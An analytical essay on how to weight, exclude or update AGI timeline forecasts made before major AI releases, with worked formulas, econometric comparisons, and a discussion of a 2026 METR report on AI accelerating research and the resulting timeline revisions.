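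Other commenters disagreed about how much of ChatGPT was new. One thought it only revealed what skilled prompt-writers could already get from GPT-3, and was puzzled that so many people saw progress. Another had found that an earlier GPT-3.5 model gave nonsensical answers to simple questions about cause and effect half the time, while ChatGPT handled them well. A later commenter tried two of those questions on several models, with only two attempts each, and got the same results from the older and newer ones, one wrong and one right. These tests are too small to settle the matter, but they suggest why it's hard to say what a well-informed person should have known in November 2022.

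Barnett's earlier forecasting model, which gave a date of 2030, presumably gave a fair chance of a fluent chatbot in 2022, so ChatGPT departed much less from the model's forecast than from Barnett's own expectations. Anyone combining old forecasts could reasonably treat these two separately, because Barnett's intuitive forecast needs a substantial discount and the model's needs little.

Only part of his revision came from using ChatGPT. His second model, for transformative AI, gave a median of 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He had come to think that companies might soon spend $10 billion or more on training, and had cut his estimate of regulatory delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. He also shortened his timelines partly because almost everyone else had, after making some allowance for a bandwagon effect. When some people shorten their timelines because others did, an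 aggregate of their new forecasts contains less new evidence than one would expect from their number.

After all this, Barnett's median date for transformative AI was about 2047. He defined transformative AI as growth in world output of more than 30% a year or something equally significant. His median was still ten years later than his model's date, mainly because he allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole picture was wrong. ChatGPT is barely relevant to those allowances, so discounting his forecast because it predates the release shouldn't change them.

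### Kokotajlo's essay of August 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a sharper test of cut-offs by date. The essay is dated 6 August 2021, almost 16 months before ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote the most plausible story he could for 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* describes a 2022 in which companies fine-tune large models into chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic, and that intellectuals consider shallow. In its account of 2023, the hype is "insane", the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and investors pour money into start-ups whose products mostly don't work yet. People worried about AI risk shorten their timelines that year, partly because talking to the chatbots is uncanny. Kokotajlo had anticipated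 both the kind of product that would change his colleagues' forecasts and the fact that they would change them.

Three later reviews graded the essay. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 statements about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 of them right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The post's own totals for the last two categories are each one too low.) The essay was less accurate about later years, with 7 of 9 statements right for 2022 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The reviewer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The worst misses were the predictions that chatbots' rapid user growth would end in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Statements about technology were more accurate than statements about society, and the essay had, if anything, underestimated capabilities.

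Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was more enthusiastic, saying that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions. He had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that an AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came. This is a colleague's assessment, since the blog's author was by then working with Kokotajlo on a new scenario.

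*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through the essay with Kokotajlo himself. Kokotajlo had foreseen models that write notes to themselves before answering, then agents that can use the web, and AI assistants becoming useful in 2026. He conceded that his predictions about propaganda and chip factories were wrong, and said he had also been wrong to think that developers would produce agents by training language models on games. The predictions are loose enough that graders can reach opposite verdicts. Collier counted Kokotajlo's claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 as a miss, while the 2025 reviewer had listed it among the most impressive hits.

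There is also a selection effect, because people reread this essay for having turned out well, and nobody has graded a batch of comparable scenarios from 2021 by the same method. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities and expected reality to diverge from his story quickly, so no one can calculate his surprise in bits. The story also stops before AGI arrives, and being right about chatbots doesn't show that he was right about AGI. Still, ChatGPT plainly wasn't much news to him, which is what matters for a cut-off, yet a rule that drops everything written before 30 November 2022 would drop this essay.

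The same rule would keep a forecast that now looks worse. In the discussion under Barnett's post, after ChatGPT's release, a sceptic went through Kokotajlo's essay year by year and predicted that tools like ChatGPT would not be effective at doing any task on their own in 2024, and would still be floundering at real-world tasks in 2026. The sceptic had tried ChatGPT and drawn the wrong conclusion, at least about 2026. When Kokotajlo replied in that thread in December 2022, he may have known things about GPT-4 that the sceptic did not, because OpenAI had hired him about a year after he wrote the essay. That concern does not apply to the essay itself.

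### Forecasts with no stated view of the next model

The surprise test is hard to apply because hardly anyone writes down what they expect of the next model. A typical survey answer gives a date for AGI but doesn't describe the steps on the way. Asking people afterwards is risky because they tend to remember having expected what happened, and those who admit they missed it, as Barnett did, may be unusually frank. But evidence from the time often exists in other forms.

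A forecaster's written reasons are the most informative evidence. Barnett had believed that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning in which a single error spoils the result. If a forecast depends on an obstacle like that and a new model overcomes it, the forecast is no longer supported, whatever year it named. The same model wouldn't weaken a forecast that AGI will come late because governments will intervene.

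Short-range forecasts let us calculate how much a release should have surprised a forecaster. Suppose a respondent who put AGI in 2060 also gave a 10% chance that a model would pass the bar exam by the end of 2023. For that respondent, GPT-4's release carried at least 3.3 bits of surprise, and more if they had assigned some of that 10% to the last nine months of the year. For another respondent who also said 2060 but gave the exam 60%, it carried at least 0.7 bits. The XPT superforecasters' answers on computing power, which Todd criticised, are evidence of this sort. They suggest that many of them would have learned something from the later releases.

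A bet gives a limit on the bettor's probability rather than an exact figure. Someone who stakes $80 to win $20 that a system won't appear by a given date should think its chance of appearing is below 20%, so its arrival gives them at least 2.3 bits of information. The terms of a bet also specify the event and the deadline, which written reasons rarely do. But people sometimes offer bets to make a point or to draw out opponents, and a small stake may reflect their mood more than their beliefs.

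If the evidence only narrows the forecaster's probability to a range, it is better to calculate the surprise at both ends. Probabilities of 20% and 60% give 2.3 and 0.7 bits of surprise, which is enough to rule out both ignoring the release and discarding the forecast. The surprise already reflects how little the forecaster knew about AI, so there is no need to discount the forecast again for that.

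## Excluding or down-weighting forecasts made before a release

Someone combining forecasts usually has many answers from before a release, a few from after it, and a rough idea of how much the two groups differ. That is enough to estimate how much weight the older answers should get, even though for most old surveys nobody can work out how much each respondent would have learned from ChatGPT or GPT-4.

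### The best weight for an older group

Suppose n people gave an AGI date before a release and m people gave one after it. The target is the average date that such forecasters would give if all of them knew about the release, not the date on which AGI will arrive. If everyone is still making some mistake after the release, it affects both groups and no choice of weights can remove it.

Individual answers vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of s years. The older group's average is also d years too late, because its members did not know about the release. Averaging n independent answers reduces the variance to s²/n, but the d-year error stays the same however many people answer. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining judgements, makes the similar point that when members of a crowd rely on the same information, their shared bias does not shrink as the crowd grows.

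If the older group's mean gets a weight of w and the newer group's mean gets 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

E(w) = w²d² + w²s²/n + (1 − w)²s²/m.

The first term comes from the missing news and the other two from chance scatter. A larger w increases the first two terms and reduces the third. The error is smallest where the derivative is zero, which means

w(d² + s²/n) = (1 − w)s²/m,

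and solving for w gives

w = (s²/m) / (s²/m + s²/n + d²).

If the older group missed nothing, d is zero and the formula reduces to n/(n + m), so every forecast counts equally. As d grows, the older group's weight approaches zero, which amounts to excluding its forecasts. Excluding them is nearly right when d² is much larger than s²/m.

If s = 15, n = 100, m = 10 and d = 13, the three terms in the denominator are 22.5, 2.25 and 169, so the best weight on the older group is 22.5/193.75, or 12%. Weighting every forecast equally would give that group 91%. The value of d is the shift in the ESPAI's HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, and the other values are illustrative.

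The expected squared error is about 142 if every forecast counts equally, 22.5 if the old forecasts are excluded, and 19.9 if they are given the best weight. The square roots give typical errors of 11.9, 4.7 and 4.5 years. Counting every forecast equally is a serious mistake here. Excluding the old ones adds about three months to the typical error, compared with using the best weight.

The number of new forecasts makes a large difference:

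| New forecasts (m) | Best weight on the 100 old ones | Typical error, best weight | Typical error, exclusion | Typical error, headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 9.9 years | 15.0 years | 13.0 years |
| 2 | 40% | 8.2 years | 10.6 years | 12.8 years |
| 10 | 12% | 4.5 years | 4.7 years | 11.9 years |
| 50 | 3% | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 8.8 years |

With only one or two new forecasts, the old ones still deserve a good deal of weight, even though they are off by 13 years. The size of the old group hardly matters. If only 10 people had answered before the release instead of 100, the best weight for the old average with ten new forecasts would be 10.5% instead of 11.6%. The other 90 answers make the old average more precise but don't correct its 13-year error. For this purpose, most of the answers in a survey of several hundred researchers add very little.

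A headcount beats exclusion only if d² is below s²(1/m + 1/n), which in the main example means d is less than about 5 years. That threshold is the variance of the difference between the two group means, so the missing news must be something that would have moved the older forecasts by less than one standard error of that difference. If the older group's forecasts clearly differ from the newer group's, that is already reason to prefer exclusion to a headcount.

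A small weight on the older forecasts can be somewhat wrong and still be better than excluding them. The expected squared error is a parabola in the weight w, so any weight between zero and twice the best one gives a lower expected error than exclusion. In the main example, that means any weight below 23%.

### Uncertain inputs and shared errors

All of these inputs are hard to estimate. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers to the 2023 ESPAI. Among researchers asked to name the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years away. That suggests a spread larger than 15 years. If s is 30, the best weight in the main example rises from 12% to 34%.

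The estimate of d is also uncertain, because with ten new forecasts the observed gap between the groups has a standard error of about 5 years. The best weight is 25% if the true d is 8 years and 6% if it is 18.

If the earlier and later forecasters are different kinds of people, the gap between their forecasts may not reflect news the earlier group lacked. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* avoids part of this problem by including only people who have made at least two forecasts. But it warns that people often use different definitions of AGI at different times, so even a change in one person's date can have little to do with news.

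The formula also assumes that, apart from the missing news, people's errors are independent. They rarely are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a simple version of this for a committee. If the biases of any two of its k members have correlation ρ, the committee removes bias about as well as

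k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent members would. Twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1.

Forecasters who read the same papers and websites could easily have errors with a correlation of 0.3. Ten new forecasts would then be worth 2.7 independent ones, and 100 old forecasts would be worth 3.3. The effect on the best weight for the older group depends on whether the two groups share the same errors. If each group has its own, the weight rises to 26%, because the new average is much less reliable than it looked. If both groups share the same error, for example because everyone underestimates regulation, the combined estimate gets worse but neither group is favoured, and the weight falls to 8%.

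Forecasters' errors may well be more correlated after a release than before it. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experiments in which people who could see one another's predictions gave more similar answers, which could make the crowd less accurate. If many forecasters shortened their timelines partly because others had, as Matthew Barnett did, ten new forecasts might contain only as much evidence about the technology as two or three independent ones.

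Members of the new group may also share an error in how they reacted to ChatGPT. Suppose this error is equally likely to be in either direction and has a variance of 25 (a typical size of 5 years). Adding 25 to the s²/m term in both the numerator and the denominator raises the best weight on the older group from 12% to 22%.

If the error is known to be an overreaction, the best weight changes much more. Suppose 5 of the 13 years between the groups are overreaction. The older group is then 8 years too late and the newer group 5 years too early, so their errors partly cancel. The best weight on the older group is 45%, which gives a typical error of 2.8 years, compared with 6.9 years if the older group is excluded. Whether to exclude old forecasts therefore depends more on how much of the shift in opinion was justified than on the size of the shift.

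### Data from before a structural break

Economists face a similar choice when the relationship they are estimating changes partway through their data, which they call a structural break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that including some data from before the break can produce better forecasts than the standard practice of using only data from after it. The older observations bias the estimate but also reduce its variance, so the total error can fall. The case for including them is stronger if the break is small, if there are few observations since the break, or if the data have become noisier. For AGI forecasts, these conditions correspond to a small d, a small m and a post-release group whose members disagree more than the older group did.

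*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the weights that minimise the error. For a single break in an average, the result is the formula above, with the size of the break written as a multiple of the scatter, λ = d/s. Observations on the same side of the break get equal weight, and each one after the break gets 1 + nλ² times the weight of each one before it. In the main example, a new forecast would count 76 times as much as an old one.

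They also calculated how much these weights help. With 90 observations before a break and 10 after it, and a break of one standard deviation, the best weights reduced the expected squared error by 40.0% compared with weighting everything equally. Discarding the older data reduced it by 39.6%. For a break half that size with only five later observations out of 100, the reductions were 9.9% and 2.9%. (These errors include the chance variation in the next observation, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those for AGI dates.)

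Those figures are for a forecaster who knows when the break happened and how large it was. In simulations where a program had to estimate both from 100 observations, its error for the smaller break was 2.2% higher than if it had ignored the break when it used estimated weights, and 3.9% higher when it discarded the older data.

AI forecasters know when OpenAI released its models, which helps somewhat. Pesaran and Timmermann also simulated the case where the date of a break is known but its size is not. For one small break, three-quarters of the way through 100 observations, discarding the older data cut the error by 25%. Estimating the best trade-off and using some of the older data cut it by 23%. In theory, keeping some old data is better, but a badly estimated weight can cancel the advantage.

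Excluding older data did poorly when Pesaran and colleagues forecast economic growth in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009. One quarter ahead, using only data from after the latest estimated break made the error 11% to 19% larger than equal weighting did, depending on how they averaged the countries. Weights that allowed for a break at any date made the error roughly a tenth smaller than equal weighting did. Much of the extra error from exclusion came from the difficulty of dating the breaks, so this result is weaker evidence against a cut-off at a release whose date is publicly known.

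The economists could see which method worked by comparing its forecasts with what happened next, and several of the methods that Pesaran and Timmermann recommend choose how much history to use in this way. Nobody can do this with AGI dates, because AGI hasn't arrived.

Keeping the old forecasts unless they differ significantly from the new ones can work poorly when there are few new ones. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) uses a rule of this kind for financial losses, selecting the longest stretch of history that doesn't fit recent data significantly worse than a shorter stretch would. That rule has hundreds of daily observations to work with, but the test has little power with a handful of AGI forecasts. If two new forecasts average 13 years earlier than 100 old ones, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors, mostly because so few people have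 answered since the release, and the rule would keep everything. If the true gap is 13 years, weighting every forecast equally then has a typical error of 12.8 years, compared with 10.6 for excluding the old forecasts and 8.2 for giving them the best weight.

### Medians and pooled distributions

The formula applies to means, but people who combine AGI forecasts often prefer a median because a few enormous answers can distort a mean. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median answer for when HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing was 50 years away, while the mean was about 457,000 years away. However, a median doesn't correct an error that most of the group shares.

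Suppose the 100 old dates are centred on 2060 and the ten new ones on 2047, with each group following a bell curve with a spread of 15 years. The median of all 110 is about 2059, almost the same as the mean. However early the new dates were, they could bring the median forward by only about two years. The remedy is a weighted median, the date with half of the total weight on either side. If the old group gets 12% of the weight, the weighted median is about 2048.

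Pooling whole distributions is also difficult because different parts of a forecast can go out of date by different amounts. The ESPAI's 10% date for HLMI moved by only two years. With the other inputs unchanged, a d of 2 years gives the older group a weight of 78% instead of 12%. A single weight for the whole curve will therefore discount the early part too heavily or the middle too lightly. Something similar happens when forecasting share prices. In *Which Past Matters?*, Chalvatzis (2026) trained twelve versions of a model on different selections of past data. A version that favoured recent months was the most accurate for the next 5 to 15 minutes, while versions that sampled past months evenly did best an hour or two ahead.

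A plain weighted average of the groups' probabilities, as in the ESPAI, also produces a wider curve when the groups disagree, for example when the older group's curve is centred 13 years later. The extra width implies more uncertainty about AGI, but if the groups differ only because one of them hadn't seen ChatGPT, the person combining the forecasts has no reason to be less certain.

The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to extreme answers than the plain average. Suppose an old forecast gives AGI a 0.1% chance by some year and a new one gives it 10%. With a weight of 12% on the old forecast, the plain average is 8.8%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 5.9%. If the old forecast were zero, the result would be zero at any positive weight, so one would have to exclude the forecast or replace the zero. Adamczewski found the geometric method unworkable on the ESPAI because many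 people's fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in almost every year. He tried capping the extremes, but the answer depended heavily on the choice of cap.

### Arguments for a cut-off

Exclusion requires only the date each forecast was made, and anyone can check whether it was applied correctly. A weight of 12% requires estimates of s and d, and people will argue about both. Subtracting d from the dates that old forecasts predict, instead of lowering their weight, could be more exact, but it depends even more on knowing d.

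Excluding old forecasts also limits the error from misjudging d. In the main example, excluding the 100 old forecasts when the forecasters had in fact missed nothing gives a typical error of 4.7 years instead of 1.4. Counting every forecast equally when the old ones are off by 13 years gives a typical error of 11.9 years instead of 4.7, so the second mistake adds more than twice as much error as the first. With ten or more independent new forecasts and a release that plainly changed opinion, exclusion is a reasonable default, and calculating a weight may not be worth the effort.

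### Problems with a cut-off

A more serious concern is that the person choosing the cut-off has usually seen the forecasts. Any release from PaLM to GPT-4 is a defensible cut-off, and the choice can change the result. The table applies three cut-offs to the 50% dates from the 2022 ESPAI (2060), the XPT superforecasters (2081), Samotsvety's second poll (2041) and the 2023 ESPAI (2047).

| Exclude forecasts made before | Forecasts left | Mean of the 50% dates |
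|---|---|---|
| PaLM, April 2022 | all four | 2057 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Samotsvety's second poll, ESPAI 2023 | 2044 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | ESPAI 2023 | 2047 |

The four projects defined the milestone differently, so none of these means is a sensible estimate of when AGI will arrive. But they show how much freedom the choice of cut-off gives. Someone who wanted an early date would choose ChatGPT's release and could give a respectable reason for it. The stricter GPT-4 cut-off gives a mean three years later because it excludes Samotsvety. Choosing the cut-off before looking at the forecasts would prevent people from picking the one that gives the date they want, but it is too late to do that for the 2022 and 2023 releases. The next best option is to publish the result under each plausible cut-off.

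The forecasts that remain after a cut-off may also come from an unusual set of people. People who change their minds after a release have much more reason to publish a new timeline than people who don't. Suppose half of all forecasters bring their dates forward by 20 years and the other half don't change theirs. The average shift is 10 years, but if those who changed their minds are twice as likely to publish again, the new forecasts will show an average shift of 13.3 years. A group that forecasts continuously can be unrepresentative too. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI, so dropping a survey of several hundred researchers in favour of such a group may introduce one bias while removing another.

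Excluding a forecast also discards the forecaster's knowledge of matters unrelated to the release. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that a forecast combines private and shared information, and that any weight on the forecast applies to both. A robotics engineer who answered the 2022 ESPAI may have had a well-founded view of how long it takes to make a machine that can do a plumber's job, and ChatGPT did little to change that. Excluding the engineer's forecast removes their knowledge of robotics along with their ignorance of ChatGPT, and down-weighting it reduces the influence of both.

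Finally, new models keep coming out. If ChatGPT justifies a cut-off, then GPT-4 arguably does too, and so do the later models that reason step by step. The day after each release, m is zero and a strict rule leaves no forecasts. The formula handles this better because it gives all the weight to the old forecasts when there are no new ones, then shifts it to the new group as answers come in. With the inputs of the main example, the new group has most of the weight once two people have answered.

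Repeated surveys of the same people reduce the need for cut-offs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives recent answers from a standing panel. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date if they do is 2050. AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the 2050 date is conditional, it would be a mistake to average it with the unconditional dates from 2022. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

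### Epoch AI's weights in January 2023

Seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, the research organisation Epoch AI published a review of timelines that weighted forecasts of different ages. Eight of its staff each divided weight among five judgement-based forecasts according to how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated on the question. Epoch averaged these weights and combined the forecasts using the weighted geometric mean of odds.

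| Forecast | When made | 50% date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2021 | 2060 | 0.12 |
| ESPAI | Summer 2022 | 2059 | 0.08 |

Cotra built a well-known model that forecasts AI from estimates of the brain's computation, and Karnofsky wrote a series of posts on the subject. Epoch refitted Samotsvety's individual forecasts, so it gives a 50% date of 2043 rather than the 2041 that Samotsvety published.

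Epoch's staff weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted them, not by date. Karnofsky's forecast was the oldest of the five but got more weight than the ESPAI, which was about a year newer. The forecast by Samotsvety's eight members got five times the weight of a survey with 738 respondents. The newest forecast got the most weight, but probably not because it was recent. Epoch had asked Samotsvety for an update, and the group met to produce it four days after the review came out. The staff had therefore probably assigned their weights with the September forecast in mind, and Epoch substituted the newer numbers afterwards.

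The staff also disagreed widely about the weights, with one giving Cotra 47% and two others giving her 5%. Epoch notes that the choice of weights affects the result less for these forecasts than for the formal models it also reviewed, whose dates differed far more.

Epoch's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2045. Excluding forecasts made before ChatGPT would have left only Samotsvety's, which would have moved that date to 2043 and raised the chance of AGI by 2030 from 25% to 28%. These changes are small, and the result would have depended entirely on eight people from one forecasting group. The cut-off would also have removed two forecasts, from Metaculus and Cotra, that already put AGI a few years earlier than Samotsvety did after seeing ChatGPT.

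## Bringing an old forecast up to date

Giving an outdated forecast less weight doesn't change the date it predicts. One can instead correct the date by shifting it as much as other people shifted their forecasts, by working out what the forecaster's own assumptions imply given the new evidence, or by collecting new answers or new inputs. Correcting a forecast keeps what the forecaster knew about other matters, but a bad correction can introduce an error that the original didn't have.

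### Borrowing other people's revisions

Suppose a researcher said in 2022 that HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2032. The 50% date in ESPAI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. Subtracting 13 years from 2032 gives 2019, three years before the researcher answered.

The mistake is to borrow the revision in calendar years. Those 13 years came off a typical wait of 38 years, and this researcher expected to wait only ten. It makes more sense to borrow the proportion. The typical wait fell from 38 years to 24, a ratio of 0.63, so the researcher's ten years become 6.3. Counting from 2023, that gives a date of about 2029. In general, if someone gave the date t in year T₀, the updated date in year T₁ is

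t′ = T₁ + r(t − T₀),

where r is the ratio of the new wait to the old one. (Part of the shortening is just the year that passed between the surveys. Taking that out first still gives 2029.)

The other ESPAI dates fit this rule fairly well. In 2022 the 10% date for HLMI was seven years away, and scaling that gap by 0.63 gives 2027, matching the 2023 survey. Subtracting 13 years would have given 2016. Across the 10% and 50% dates for both HLMI and full automation of labour, the revisions ranged from 2 to 48 years, but the ratios were all between 0.50 and 0.66.

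It is convenient to update a probability by multiplying its odds. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which multiplies the odds by about three. Applying the same multiplier to another forecast would raise 5% to 14%, or 40% to 67%. Adding 20 percentage points instead would raise a 90% forecast to an impossible 110%.

Election forecasters have the same problem when the latest poll in a state is several weeks old. FiveThirtyEight's presidential model used a trend-line adjustment. If the race had moved three points towards one candidate since the poll, the model shifted the old result by roughly that much. The forecasters estimated the movement largely by comparing successive polls from the same firm, since two firms can get different results even when no voter has changed their mind. AGI forecasts from 2022 and 2023 allow very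 few comparisons of this kind. The ESPAI's ratio of 0.63 compares two mostly different samples, and it is weaker evidence about people who aren't AI researchers.

An updated forecast depends heavily on whose revision is used. The XPT superforecasters' median of 2081 was 59 years away when they gave it. Applying the ESPAI ratio to that wait moves the median to 2060. On the stricter Metaculus question, the wait fell from about 35 years to 8.5 between spring 2022 and spring 2023. That is a ratio of 0.24, which would move the median to 2037. Using the Metaculus ratio counts some news twice, because the superforecasters answered in October 2022 and by then had had six months to take account of PaLM and DALL-E 2.

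The superforecasters may not have wanted their forecasts adjusted, since they barely changed their answers to the one related question that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated that winter. Someone who hasn't revised a forecast may not have caught up with the news, or may have followed it closely and decided that it doesn't matter much. Moving the date is a reasonable guess at the first person's current opinion. For the second person, it replaces a considered disagreement with the majority view, so the combined forecast overstates how much the forecasters agree.

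The method can also be circular. Shifting the 2022 ESPAI forecast by the difference between the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives 2047, which is the 2023 result. Averaging the shifted forecast with the 2023 one adds no information about the date, though it appears to add 738 respondents. The size of the shift has to come from a third source or from people who answered both surveys.

### Conditioning on the event

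One can also ask how the forecaster should have reacted to the event, given what they already believed, rather than how other people reacted. This means applying Bayes' rule to how likely the forecaster thought various kinds of future were and how likely the event was in each.

Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster thought AI progress might turn out to be fast, medium or slow, and had a view on whether a system like ChatGPT would appear by the end of 2022.

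| World | Prior chance | Chance of a ChatGPT-like system by end of 2022 | Product | Updated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 80% | 8% | 31% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 12% | 46% |
| Slow | 60% | 10% | 6% | 23% |

The products add up to 26%, the overall chance the forecaster gave to such a system. Dividing each product by 26% gives the last column. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 in the fast world, 40% in the medium one and 5% in the slow one, the forecaster's overall chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 24% to 47%.

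By the same numbers, if no such system had appeared, the probability of the slow world should have risen to 73% and the chance of AGI by 2040 should have dropped to 16%. This is a useful check on large revisions made after a release, because a forecaster who wouldn't have lowered their estimate without the release shouldn't have raised it so much because of it.

The middle figures affect the result only through their ratios, here 8 to 4 to 1, and hardly anyone wrote such figures down in advance. If the forecaster had thought the three worlds less different, with chances of 50%, 40% and 30%, the probability of AGI by 2040 would have risen only to 29%. Someone filling in those numbers in 2026 for a forecaster of 2021 can defend almost any answer between 29% and the original result.

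A forecaster who updates on several releases in a row should use the chance of each release given the ones before it. Once ChatGPT existed, a stronger model from the same company a few months later was likely in all three worlds. GPT-4 should therefore have moved the forecaster much less than applying the 8 to 4 to 1 ratio a second time, which would push the fast world up to 54% and the slow one down to 5%.

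### The METR report and a model that missed it

A computer model avoids some of this guesswork because it already contains a probability for the event. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, conditioned a model less than three months old on news to which the model had assigned a very low probability.

Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they looked at internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

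The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

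Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) took the report to imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about that figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.) Their model simulates many possible futures, each with its own values for the uncertain inputs. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of less than 4%, which corresponds to at least 4.6 bits of surprise.

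They then discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate and looked at when the rest reached a superhuman AI researcher. They define this milestone, roughly, as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This method is a crude form of Bayes' rule because it treats each future as either fitting the evidence or not. The median date among the remaining futures was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

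The February 2027 date is fragile because it rests on few runs. If fewer than 4% of the runs fit, a batch of 1,000 leaves fewer than 40, and those come from the extremes of the input distributions. There was little reason to get the extremes right, because they hardly affected the original median, but they determine the result after filtering. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, made the dates later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November were accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 implies.

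The surviving runs may also match the evidence for the wrong reason. In the median surviving run, AI systems were as good as a median human researcher at research taste, roughly the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying, by September 2026. If the real acceleration had another cause, a run in which AI systems have good research taste would get November right but could still get 2027 wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely driver. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence for shorter timelines but leaves open whether the speed-up comes from coding help, better performance at research itself, or something else.

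The filter can't consider the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Suppose someone had given that possibility 10% in August, and thought that a better model would have given METR's finding a 30% chance. After the report, the chance that the model is wrong rises to

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 45%.

Nearly half the probability should then go to some other model, whose predictions can't be inferred from the filtered runs. That share grows as the probability the original model assigned to the event falls.

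In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated what full automation of coding would require in three ways, and were mildly encouraged when all three gave similar dates. The agreement was some reason for confidence, but all three estimates fed into the same model, so it couldn't expose a fault in the rest of that model.

Lifland and colleagues considered whether different parameter values or changes to the model's structure could explain why it missed, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the version from the previous December, predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. That assumption is suspect, and METR's finding bears directly on it.

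The filter leaves so few runs that the authors were sensible not to adopt February 2027 as their forecast and to run several simpler extrapolations as well. Those mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The authors all ended up thinking that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Progress might stall after that, perhaps because data from other fields are hard to collect, and the report gives no evidence about whether it would. In the terms of the worked example, the report is equally likely whether or not such a bottleneck exists, so it can't change the odds that one does.

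Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, and so almost certainly saw the news. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the revisions that followed the report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's new expectation of superintelligence by 2030, but it also has a section on the many sceptics. Anyone who used the revisions in that collection to update old forecasts would be attributing to the sceptics changes of view they had not expressed.

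### Replacing the inputs

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is easier to update than a survey answer because readers can see how she reached her forecast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using the human brain as a guide. She then used trends in algorithms, hardware prices and willingness to spend to project when someone could afford that much. The median forecast was 2050. In 2022, some months before ChatGPT, she revisited the argument and moved her own median to 2040.

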